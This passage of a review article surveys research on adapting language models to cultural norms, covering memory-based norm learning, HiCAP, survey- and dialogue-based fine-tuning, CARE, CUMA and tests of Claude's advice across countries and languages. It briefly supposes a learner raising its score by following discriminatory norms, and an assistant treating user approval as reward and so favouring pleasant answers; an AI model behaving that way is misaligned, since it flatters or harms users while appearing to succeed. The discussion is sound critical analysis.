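| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

The average score is the share of sessions scored 1 (full success) minus the share scored −1 (violation). Gemma4-E4B's rise from 0.13 to 0.34 therefore means that its rate of full success exceeded its rate of violation by 34 percentage points, up from 13, though the model still failed often. The Llama models broke norms more often than they fully followed them, even with the best method.

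Updating after each session gave the best average for all six models, and each improvement over the unaided model was statistically significant. Updating at every turn helped the Gemma and Qwen models but made the Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify noise. A single cool reply could mean that the learner caused offence or that the other person is busy, so the whole conversation and its score are better evidence for a rule. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of update frequency, though, because one method records a particular person's beliefs and desires and the other records general norms.

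Some of Gemma4-E4B's improvement came before it could have learned anything from playing a scenario. With reflective memory, it scored 0.19 on the first attempt, compared with 0.13 for the unaided model. Lessons from similar scenarios, the reputation score in the prompt or chance could account for the difference. The larger rise, from 0.19 to 0.34, came after the first attempt.

Most of the learning happened quickly, and a third attempt didn't consistently improve on the second. In a separate test with five attempts, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 0.21 on the first to 0.35 on the fifth. The method also worked in conversations in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, where Gemma4-E4B's average rose from 0.12 to 0.33.

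### New scenes and invented norms

A model that replays a scenario can correct a particular mistake without learning the custom behind it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether two models' stored lessons helped on scenarios they had never played. With the lessons, Gemma4-E4B scored 0.12 higher, compared with a gain of 0.21 on repeated scenarios. Qwen3-8B scored 0.06 higher, with no improvement on the Saudi scenarios, compared with a gain of 0.18 on repeated ones. About half of Gemma4-E4B's gain and a third of Qwen3-8B's therefore carried over to new scenarios.

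Even on new scenes, the lessons might only bring out customs a model learned in pretraining. To test this, the researchers changed real norms into ones a model would not have learned there. "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a rule about paying respect to children. Another required customers to be rude and long-winded. The researchers called the other person "Agent 12345" and stated no culture, so the learner couldn't infer the rules from a name or country.

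Across 15 such scenarios, Gemma4-E4B scored −0.422 without memory and −0.033 with it. This is some of the study's best evidence that a model can learn a norm from other people's reactions, because what the model already knew would have misled it. But the test was small, violations still slightly outnumbered full successes with memory, and the upward trend from one attempt to the next was not statistically significant.

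### The gap between inferring a norm and following it

Liu and colleagues compared each learner's stored rules with the norms it was supposed to discover, using a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers to measure how similar they were in meaning. The learners' rules were much closer to the hidden norms than randomly paired norms from the same culture were. In the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models inferred rules of about the same quality, but Gemma4-E4B behaved much better than the smaller Gemma4-E2B, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.16. The researchers conclude that models differed mainly in how well they used the rules, not in how well they inferred them. The two Qwen models in the table don't show this pattern, as the smaller one scored slightly higher.

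The researchers' examples are another reason for caution, because a rule can be on the right subject but leave out the specific norm. In one Japanese scenario, the hidden norm was that a host often greets everyone with a short speech before turning to business. Gemma4-E4B's rule was that respect for the host's pace matters more than taking the initiative, which is sensible advice but doesn't mention a speech. Some failures that look like poor use of a good rule may come from rules that are too vague to follow.

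The distinction still matters for developers because the two problems need different fixes. An agent that can't work out a norm needs better feedback or a person to explain it. If the agent has written down the right norm but doesn't follow it, more notes won't help, and the developer needs a more capable model or a prompt that turns the norm into a specific action.

### How far the results reach

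The main learners had about two to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading assistants. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.18 to 0.31 with reflective memory, so the benefit isn't confined to the smallest models. Much stronger models might need the notes less because they already know the customs, or they might make better use of them, but the study doesn't establish which.

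The partners were also simulated. Their instructions required them to refuse whenever the learner missed even one norm, however good the proposal. But real people are often more forgiving with foreigners, and they may also explain a custom or hide their annoyance completely. A simulated partner that always reacts to a mistake gives the learner unusually clear feedback.

The same model played the other person and judged the conversations, though it had no memory of the role when judging. Human reviewers accepted about 92% of its verdicts in a sample of 60 conversations. In another check of 60 successful conversations, the model playing the other person had given away a norm in about 8%. People from the five countries found 96% of 100 sampled scenarios plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the stereotypes they found concerned Japanese women. These checks make it unlikely that errors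 explain the whole improvement, but a learner could still learn a language model's idea of Japanese manners instead of what Japanese people expect.

A deeper limit is that the reputation score rewards compliance without showing whether complying was right. In the test with invented norms, the procedure that teaches a learner to respect its elders would also teach it to be rude to shop staff. If a community expected women to stay silent in meetings, a learner could raise its score by never asking a woman for her opinion.

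A higher score doesn't show that the learner's values have changed, since an orchard manager who becomes more direct with Stacey may only have learned what works with her. But the prompt calls the stored lessons "your norms" and tells the learner to follow them. A heading such as "what people here may expect" would give the model the same information without telling it to adopt the expectations as its own. This wording matters more when the agent advises a user, who may want to know what her relatives expect and then decide not to follow those expectations.

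An assistant also has no judge with a list of the correct norms. The nearest equivalent might be the user's approval, which would reward pleasant answers as well as culturally suitable ones. If the assistant told the woman with the job offer something she didn't want to hear and she objected, it might mistake her being upset for a norm of her culture and store it as a rule.

### HiCAP: a cultural tone adjusted for personality

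Even an accurate norm may not suit every member of a culture. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to allow for this in *HiCAP* by combining culture with personality. Unlike the other systems in this section, HiCAP requires a developer to first change the weights of the model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The model then adjusts its style during each conversation according to a profile.

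HiCAP's profile contains one culture, such as Japanese or British, and a high or low setting for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If nobody supplies one, HiCAP infers it from the dialogue. It uses the profile to fill in a written instruction about tone and role, and retrieves example dialogues from a collection of about 1.2 million utterances.

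The profile also acts inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and HiCAP adds a gate to each one. The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the layer's new computation replaces what came before:

gate = (1 − α) × culture gate + α × personality gate.

The culture gate is the same for every word and sets a general level of politeness and formality, while the personality gate can change from word to word. The model combines them using α, a learned weight on the personality gate. This weight increases in later layers, so culture has more influence in the early layers and personality has more in the later ones. For example, if a number in the culture gate is 0.4 and the matching number in the personality gate is 0.8, the combined value is 0.5 when α is 0.25 and 0.7 when α is 0.75. Training also penalises the model if its average gate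 drifts far from the culture gate, which keeps personality from completely overriding the cultural tone.

Shen and colleagues tested HiCAP on CPED, a collection of dialogues from 40 Chinese television dramas, and on CulturalPersonas, which has 3,000 questions about everyday situations in six countries. HiCAP beat GPT-4o and several other large models on all six measures for CPED and on four of six for CulturalPersonas. The margins over GPT-4o were small. On BLEU, which scores word overlap out of 100, HiCAP scored 18.8 against GPT-4o's 18.2 on CPED, and 17.6 against 17.1 on CulturalPersonas. It also identified speakers' personality traits in CPED with an average accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier method.

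These measures cover overlap with reference answers, fluency and variety of vocabulary, but none directly measures whether a reply suits someone's culture. CPED can't test whether the culture gate can tell cultures apart, since all its dialogues come from Chinese dramas. Replies became less varied and less fluent when the researchers removed the gates, but the researchers didn't report results for removing only the culture gate. The benefit could therefore come mainly from personality or from the extra trainable parts.

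A further test, on CulturalPersonas, addressed cultural fit more directly by comparing the distribution of personality traits in HiCAP's answers with a target for each country. Although HiCAP was trained to infer culture, naming the country explicitly brought its answers closer to the target. The improvements were largest for South Africa, India and Saudi Arabia and smaller for the United States.

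HiCAP's examples also leave open whose personality the agent should express. In one, a reserved Japanese persona says it prefers small conversations at a birthday party. The character is believable, but a shy Japanese user who asks for help with a party may not want a shy assistant. She may want one that understands why a crowded room is hard for her and suggests how to get through the evening.

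## Training an agent towards a culture's norms and values

A cultural instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and even then the model may not follow it. Training changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour lasts without an instruction, but it is harder to inspect or undo. Many of the studies below reduce the computing resources needed for training by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then runs on W + BA. The added BA is called an adapter, and a developer can store one per culture and swap them on a single shared model.

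The methods differ mainly in where the training examples come from.

### Survey answers and written narratives

The most direct source of training data is a survey. Each example pairs a question, such as how important family is, with a country's typical answer, and the model learns to produce that answer. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey (WVS) answers. In other runs they used Wikipedia articles about the culture, the everyday scenes from NormAd, or combinations of the three. They tested the adapters on recognising offensive messages in 68,607 texts from the ten cultures.

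Training on survey answers alone gave mixed results. The average F1 score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but that of the assistant version fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The base model's gain may not reflect much cultural learning, because its share of invalid replies also fell, from 20% to 15%. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at following instructions without necessarily improving its grasp of cultural values.

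They also checked whether each adapter had learned something specific to its culture. If the Korean adapter has, it should do better on Korean texts than the other nine do. Their measure is

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ,

where Mⱼᵢ is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. A score of 1 means that no adapter ever beats the local one.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
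|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the combination of survey answers and NormAd scenes beat survey answers alone on all three models. That makes sense, since a model can't learn from "family is very important" how people would take a joke about someone's mother, whereas a scene connects a value to an act. But C-DIST would give a perfect score of 1 even if training had no effect, because ten identical adapters would tie on every test. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its adapters are distinctive or that they barely differ.

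Training on narratives alone also made the Llama assistant do worse on a test of general knowledge. It scored 19.6 after training on the NormAd narratives, compared with 42.8 after training on the survey and 50.4 after training on both. The low score was probably because the assistant had become worse at following instructions.

### CulturePark: opinions from simulated conversations

A survey answer such as "strongly agree" comes without reasons. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate reasons through conversation. It started from about 4,100 questions and answers in the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, GPT-3.5 played both sides of a discussion between Lily, from an English-speaking culture, and a character from the target culture, such as Abdul for Arabic culture. The prompt included the survey answer from Abdul's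 culture and required him to stick to it, because otherwise he contradicted it.

A model then extracted the opinions about the target culture, discarded any that were irrelevant or conflicted with the survey, and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000 training samples. One sample is based on a question about making one's parents proud, and its answer reads: "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success." Li and colleagues used the samples to train eight versions of GPT-3.5, one each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish culture.

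The main test was again content moderation, including hate speech and spam. The trained models beat GPT-4 on five of the eight cultures. In the four cultures with detailed results, F1 scores rose from 0.37 to 0.51 for Arabic, from 0.45 to 0.69 for Chinese and from 0.54 to 0.64 for Bengali, but only from 0.59 to 0.60 for Portuguese. Conversation seems to have helped, since models did worse when trained on lists of ten reasons that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written directly.

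Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to learn about a culture by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, and then to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a test. Those who used CulturePark came closer to the national scores (an average distance of 176, against 216) and enjoyed it more. Many found GPT-4 vague. However, only two people used each model for each culture. Answers were also scored by how closely they matched a national average, so someone could do well by learning a stereotype.

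### CLCA: learning values from behaviour

CulturePark starts with a culture's opinions, in the hope that suitable behaviour will follow. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) took the reverse approach in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. Their method, CLCA, is inspired by the way children learn values by imitating people, receiving instruction and working out what others intend. It trains the model on ordinary social encounters and uses survey questions only for testing.

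The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 adapts social scenarios to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Anthony becomes Henrik or Kenji, and a London bar becomes a teahouse in Suzhou. Other scenarios start from collections of social norms. Each has a setting, two characters and a private goal for each character.
2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters. Their instructions include a description of the culture based on its Hofstede scores and its place on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" for China.
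3. GPT-4 judges whether each conversation is well written and fits the culture, then criticises its own judgement. Of roughly 2,100 conversations, 509 survived.
4. A model labels the intent behind each turn. Some labels are generic, such as "offering help". Others explain the turn by a cultural expectation, for example that a junior person should sound humble when praising a senior colleague's project.
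5. Smaller models train on two tasks. They learn to produce each character's lines, and to state the intent behind a line and its relevance to the culture.

To test the result, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 real WVS respondents from each country. They described each one to the model, including age, education and occupation, and had it answer 44 questions on social values and norms as that person. They compared the model's answers with the survey's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single question is

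D = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)],

where P(k) is the share of the model's answers that chose option k and Q(k) is the share of people's. Zero is a perfect match. The table gives the average divergence before and after training.

| Model | China | Germany | UK | Mexico | Japan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.596 → 0.546 | 0.672 → 0.494 | 0.627 → 0.551 | 0.539 → 0.463 | 0.572 → 0.502 | 0.601 → 0.511 |
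| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.617 → 0.534 | 0.690 → 0.673 | 0.663 → 0.670 | 0.567 → 0.553 | 0.622 → 0.610 | 0.632 → 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.594 → 0.567 | 0.648 → 0.621 | 0.638 → 0.635 | 0.558 → 0.568 | 0.602 → 0.574 | 0.608 → 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.569 → 0.592 | 0.461 → 0.461 | 0.422 → 0.444 | 0.451 → 0.439 | 0.505 → 0.505 | 0.482 → 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 → 0.561 | 0.607 → 0.490 | 0.604 → 0.641 | 0.513 → 0.456 | 0.623 → 0.613 | 0.596 → 0.552 |
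| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.638 → 0.613 | 0.559 → 0.517 | 0.521 → 0.506 | 0.519 → 0.443 | 0.637 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.532 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.622 → 0.617 | 0.641 → 0.641 | 0.625 → 0.618 | 0.507 → 0.507 | 0.646 → 0.634 | 0.608 → 0.603 |

Six of the seven models moved closer to the survey on average, and Llama 3.1 8B moved furthest. It also matched individual respondents' answers 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, although it improved a little when the questions were in the local languages. Even before training, it was closer to the survey than Llama was after training. The amount of data doesn't explain the differences between countries. Three models got worse on the UK, which had the most conversations, and none got worse on Japan, which had the fewest.

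Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on other material to find out what had caused the improvement:

| Training data | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Conversations and intents (CLCA) | 0.511 |
| The same without filtering | 0.564 |
| Conversations only | 0.570 |
| Intents only | 0.604 |
| Conversations about maths problems | 0.582 |
| Conversations about facts from Wikipedia pages on each culture | 0.601 |
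| Role-play about local food, holidays and music | 0.613 |

Conversations about cultural facts didn't help, which fits the distinction between knowing about a culture and adapting to it. The maths conversations produced about a fifth of CLCA's gain, so a small part of the improvement may come from almost any extra training. The intent labels helped only when combined with the conversations.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The role-players' instructions used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is built from WVS answers, so they already contained a rough summary of the answers the model was meant to match. The model also answers as a described person, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean it would advise a Mexican shopkeeper differently.

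### The model's own answers, and written critiques

Both methods need outside material, such as survey answers or collections of norms. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) presents CultureSPA, which doesn't need large amounts of external cultural data because the model trains on culture-related examples it generates itself. This brought its answers closer to WVS answers across 18 countries, which suggests the model already contained relevant information it wasn't using.

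Training a model on its own answers takes few resources, and it could help when the model has knowledge of a culture but gives a default answer instead of using it. It can't teach the model a custom that was absent from its earlier training, and if the model's picture of Nigerians is crude, the training will reinforce that picture.

CulFiT, another method that Bagheri Nezhad reviews, trains on synthetic critiques in several languages. A critique can carry more information than a score. If an agent helps someone plan a dinner in Delhi and doesn't mention eating with the right hand, a critique can name the omission, whereas a score of 4 out of 10 only indicates that something was wrong. But the critic is a model too, so the agent would also learn its mistakes about Delhi.

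### CARE: preferences of native speakers

People from a culture can judge answers directly. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 31,700 responses. Existing datasets had few questions about social norms, so native speakers studying abroad wrote more, taking ideas from online posts about culture shock. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

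Guo and colleagues mainly trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question. They took the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. Suppose a user asks in Japanese what to do when a new client hands over a business card. The preferred answer might be to take it with both hands, read it and lay it on the table. The rejected answer might be to say thanks and slip it into a back pocket. For each pair, DPO minimises

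L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the two-handed answer twice as likely as before and the back-pocket answer half as likely. The bracket becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.39. With β = 1, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

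The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 held-out questions per culture, in the local language, before and after training:

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

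Every average rose. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger starting point benefit more. Mistral's small gains fit that conclusion, but Llama began nearly as low and gained the most in Chinese.

The DPO formula doesn't represent why one answer is better. From the business-card pair, a model could learn a Japanese custom or just learn to write longer, more careful answers. The nine models that wrote the responses ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so many pairs probably contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Some of the gain may therefore be in general quality, but probably not all of it, because CARE worked better than general-purpose preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size.

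Most of CARE's content is also closer to knowledge and manners than to moral judgement. One of its five categories covers social norms and another covers opinions, while the other three cover topics such as local foods, everyday facts and proverbs.

### One model per culture, or one model for everyone

CulturePark produces a separate model for each culture. These models are simple to build, and people from each culture can examine theirs separately. But someone has to decide which model a user gets. A woman who grew up in Turkey and works in Berlin would have to choose between a Turkish model and a German one, or switch between them.

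Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, train a single model that takes a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". It contains eight LoRA adapters, called experts. A small component called a router reads the text and the description together, picks two experts and decides how much each one counts. For an input h, a layer's output is

h′ = Wh + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh,

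where gᵢ is the weight on expert i and is zero for the six experts not in use. Users with similar backgrounds tend to share experts, and nobody has to assign an expert to a country.

Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary training fails because different groups' answers push the same weights in opposite directions, leaving the model with an average that suits none of them. In their test on WVS questions, Qwen3 8B without training gave the right answer for a described respondent 31.7% of the time, or 34.9% when prompted to answer as that person. Ordinary training of all its weights raised this to 45.5%, and CUMA reached 50.6%. CUMA's accuracy was still 47.1% when the router didn't receive the user's description, so routing by background accounts for a modest part of the improvement.

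The theory behind CUMA is weaker than these results. Its proof that ordinary models collapse to an average applies only to a model that ignores who is asking and can produce only one cluster of answers. A language model with the user's profile in its prompt has neither limitation. The theory also assumes that differences between groups are much larger than differences within them. Sun and colleagues define this assumption in terms of a model's internal representations, but as a description of people it conflicts with Taras and colleagues' findings on variation within countries.

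CUMA did nearly as well for user profiles left out of its training (48.1%), which is useful because no developer can collect data on every combination of age, religion and country. But it needs those details to work, and users may not want to give them. Sun and colleagues didn't compare CUMA with separate models for each culture, so the better design is still unknown.

A third option is for regional developers to build a model for one part of the world from the start, often with extra pretraining in its languages. This can add knowledge that a small adapter might not. Li and colleagues compared CulturePark with several such models. On two Chinese moderation tasks, their model averaged 0.69, compared with 0.39 for Taiwan LLM and 0.30 for SeaLLM, a Southeast Asian model. But CulturePark started from GPT-3.5, which scored 0.45 on Chinese moderation without cultural training, so the gap reflects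 the underlying models more than regional development. A regional developer may also know its users better, though it may have to answer to its own government.

### Learning the culture or learning the test

When training on Mexican data makes a model better at questions about Mexico, one way to check whether it learned about Mexico specifically is to test the same model on questions about China. *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l’adaptation des grands modèles de langues* (Le Bellier, 2026), presented at the French student conference RECITAL, reports this kind of test for six countries.

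The questions came from BLEnD, a collection about everyday life around the world. One is about a common snack for preschool children in Spain, and its options are candy, cilok, egg and fruit, each taken from a different country's answers. Le Bellier trained OLMo 7B separately for each country, using two methods. Prompt-tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns 16 artificial words to put in front of every question. Prefix-tuning learns similar additions for every layer of the model and trains about 1,000 times as many parameters. None of the test questions used a template from the training data.

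Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning both worked well on the country used for training. Accuracy on Algeria, for example, rose from 55% to 73% with prompt-tuning and 74% with prefix-tuning. With prefix-tuning, every model also improved on the five countries it wasn't trained on. The model trained on Iran rose to 66% on Algeria and from 74% to 79% on Spain. Prompt-tuning was less consistent across countries. It improved accuracy for 18 of the 30 pairs of training country and different test country, and training on Spain, Mexico or South Korea lowered accuracy on Iran.

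Averaged across Le Bellier's results, prefix-tuning raised a model's score by about 12 points on the country it was trained on and about 5 on the others. So around 5 of the 12 points would probably have come from training on any other country in the set, and about 7 seem specific to the country itself. These figures are rough because scores varied by several points between runs.

The shared 5-point gain could come from getting used to the test format. To check, Le Bellier trained another model on the same kinds of questions with the country names removed. It did worse than the untrained model on all six countries, and she concluded that learning the format wasn't enough to explain the gains. But without a country, the questions have no single right answer, since candy, cilok, egg and fruit are all common snacks somewhere. The model was therefore training on nearly random labels, and it scored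 only 28% on its own test, where guessing would give 25%. The control also used prompt-tuning, while the consistent gains on other countries came from prefix-tuning. Training on multiple-choice questions about chemistry would be a fairer test, since they have the same format and definite answers.

A possibility between the two is that training on any country teaches a model to take into account the country named in the question, which would help with every country without adding knowledge of any. CARE offers some support for this. When Guo and colleagues mixed questions about foreign cultures with local ones, the average score on Arab culture rose from 2.98 to 3.50, and the score on Chinese culture rose from 4.69 to 4.87.

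### Stereotypes and majorities

A model that writes training dialogues can put its own stereotypes into them. In one of CLCA's Chinese conversations, a security guard tells a tourist where the restroom is, then offers to escort him there. The label attributes the offer to the courtesy Chinese culture requires towards older people. The tourist is 45 and the guard is 35. A model trained on this example may learn to mistake odd dialogue for Chinese deference.

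Liu and colleagues had people from each country check a small sample of the labels. These checkers accepted 92% of the cultural explanations for Japan but only 61% for Germany. Evaluators could also disagree completely, with one calling a conversation excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture. Filtering with GPT-4 improved the scores, but a filter won't catch stereotypes it shares with the generator.

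Human ratings avoid part of this problem. CARE's raters agreed closely with one another, but there were few of them. For Arab culture, two people provided the main ratings and a third checked a sample. Their agreement doesn't show that they represent the views of people from Morocco to Iraq.

Survey data represents far more people, but training can still discard minority views. CulturePark gives each character a single answer that stands for the whole culture. If 70% of people in a country think an adult child should stay near ageing parents, the character from that country would defend staying in every dialogue, and the training data would leave out the views of the other 30%.

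Training on individual respondents' answers is better, because the loss is then lowest when the model gives "stay" a probability of 0.7. But an agent that always chooses its most probable answer will still tell everyone to stay. Adding personal details, as CUMA does, helps only if the details predict who disagrees, and two sisters of similar age, education and religion may want opposite things.

### From questionnaires to conversation

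Most of these gains are on multiple-choice questions or classification tasks. Bagheri Nezhad cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which open-ended tests led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, partly because a fixed list of options leaves no room for uncertainty or a second plausible answer. A model's survey answers can also shift with small changes in wording. Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that training an assistant on survey answers made it worse at a task the training was supposed to improve.

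There is some evidence that training can improve what a model writes as well as which option it picks. Some of it comes from CARE, whose test questions have no answer options. Sun and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that links people's profiles to their real conversations with language models, and had GPT-4o compare trained models' replies with the original model's. GPT-4o preferred CUMA's replies to the original's 76.8% of the time, and preferred those of a model with all its weights trained in the ordinary way 65.2% of the time. Human experts mostly agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 100 comparisons from a related test.

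A reply can suit a user better because of its tone, its local detail or its moral judgement, and a preference score combines all three. CulturePark's training answers are in the first person, so a model might learn to speak as someone who puts her parents' happiness first, whereas the woman with the job offer needs advice that takes account of her relatives' views. A researcher could test which of the two the model had learned by comparing its advice to users who differ only in culture.

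## What current assistants do when the user's language or country changes

To test how an assistant's advice varies with a user's culture, researchers have repeated the same question and changed only the country the user mentions or only the language. Their results seem to conflict. Mentioning a country made almost no difference to the moral positions in Claude's advice, but Claude and other assistants express somewhat different values in different languages.

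### The same dilemma from twelve countries

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly, about subjects such as abortion, women as leaders and military rule. Claude answered each question both as a survey item and rewritten as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The grandparents want the parent to tell him that homosexuality is wrong, and the parent's wife wants to support him.

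Claude answered each dilemma once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A separate instance of Claude placed the advice in each reply on the survey question's scale. It also recorded whether the reply gave a clear recommendation, discussed several views but leaned towards one, gave several views equal weight, or left the matter to the user's own values or culture.

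The advice hardly changed. Pourdavood expressed each country's overall shift as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The effects ranged from −0.174 for Bangladesh to 0.089 for France, and their average size was 0.108. None was statistically significant. In fact, if mentioning a country had no effect at all, random variation across 55 dilemmas would still produce an average size of about

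√(2 / (π × 55)) ≈ 0.108.

An average over all the questions can hide changes, though. A move towards more conservative opinion might lower the score for homosexuality and raise the score for the death penalty, and the two would partly cancel out. Pourdavood therefore also compared the replies one by one for the 11 countries with survey data. The score didn't change in 75% of the 545 comparisons. It moved towards the country's average opinion in 83 and away from it in 55. The difference of 28 is about 5% of all the comparisons, so there may be a slight pull towards local opinion. Some of the 138 changes would probably have happened anyway, because Claude's wording varies between attempts and it answered each version only once.

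In the paper's detailed results, the mix of styles in Claude's replies was much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany, which gives little support to the summary's claim that Claude adjusted its framing to the country. Of all replies, 61.4% leaned towards one view after discussing several, 29.8% gave a clear recommendation, 5.3% were evenly balanced, and 3.5% deferred to the user's values or culture. The style varied far more by subject than by country. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in only 13% of replies about contested moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

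### What a score for the advice leaves out

A user's location is weak evidence of their own values. The parent in the example has also already described a traditional family, so an adviser learns less from the mention of Egypt than they would if the parent had given no background. An adviser could therefore take culture seriously and still see no reason to change the recommendation.

The survey scale also misses some useful kinds of adaptation. Nigerian law punishes same-sex relationships with prison, so a good reply to a Nigerian parent might support the son as firmly as a reply to a Swedish parent, but add a warning about who else should be told. Both replies would get the same score. Pourdavood concludes that users in Bangladesh and Sweden get the same underlying guidance despite different laws and consequences. The scores support this conclusion about Claude's moral position, but they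 don't show whether Claude took the laws and consequences into account. Of the five kinds of adaptation described earlier, the test showed no sign of a large change in Claude's verdicts, and it didn't measure how Claude applied the same values to different circumstances.

The cue was also weak, because these users only mentioned where they were. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT models to answer as an average person from a given country. Pourdavood notes that a fuller description of local norms might have had a larger effect.

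### Whether Claude's values are outside the human range

The paper's most striking claim comes from the survey version. Pourdavood asked each question five times and told Claude to choose the option that best represented its view. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of the averages for all 90 countries. Examples include:

| Question | Scale | Claude's answer | Range of country averages |
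|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Men make better leaders | 1–4 | 4 (strongest disagreement) | 1.73–3.69 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours | 1–2 | 2 (no objection) | 1.01–1.64 |

Pourdavood takes this to mean that Claude holds positions that no human population holds, but this compares one respondent's answers with country averages. Anyone who answers 10 on homosexuality is also above every country's average, and millions of people would give that answer. The problem is clearest in the question about neighbours, which has only two possible answers, 1 and 2. Both are outside the range of country averages, 1.01 to 1.64, so everyone who answered the question was "beyond" all 90 countries. An average of 1.64 means that 64% of people in the most tolerant country gave the same answer as Claude.

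A fairer test would compare Claude with individual respondents and count how many gave similar answers. Claude chose the most tolerant option on all eight questions about neighbours and the most egalitarian option on women's leadership and earnings. That combination may be uncommon, but national averages can't show how uncommon. Pourdavood also combined relevant answers into a score for self-expression values, one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Claude scored higher than every country, but only slightly higher than Denmark (1.881 against 1.869).

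The evidence about which countries Claude resembles is stronger. Its answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's averages, 0.85 with the Netherlands' and 0.28 with Libya's. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure that Claude is closer to Germans than to Americans. The pattern also held without the instruction to choose an option. Claude refused to answer 44% of the time instead of 15%, but where it answered under both conditions, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar answers to Sonnet 4.

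Pourdavood suggests that the cause is Claude's constitution, a set of written principles that Anthropic uses in training. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response could push answers towards the end of a scale. This is plausible, but the study included only Anthropic models, so it had no model trained without a constitution for comparison. Both models are also older than the current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026.

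### The values Claude expresses in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) uses real conversations instead of test questions. Its researchers grouped the 3,307 values found by Huang and colleagues into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai). Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which of the 339 values appeared in Claude's replies, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

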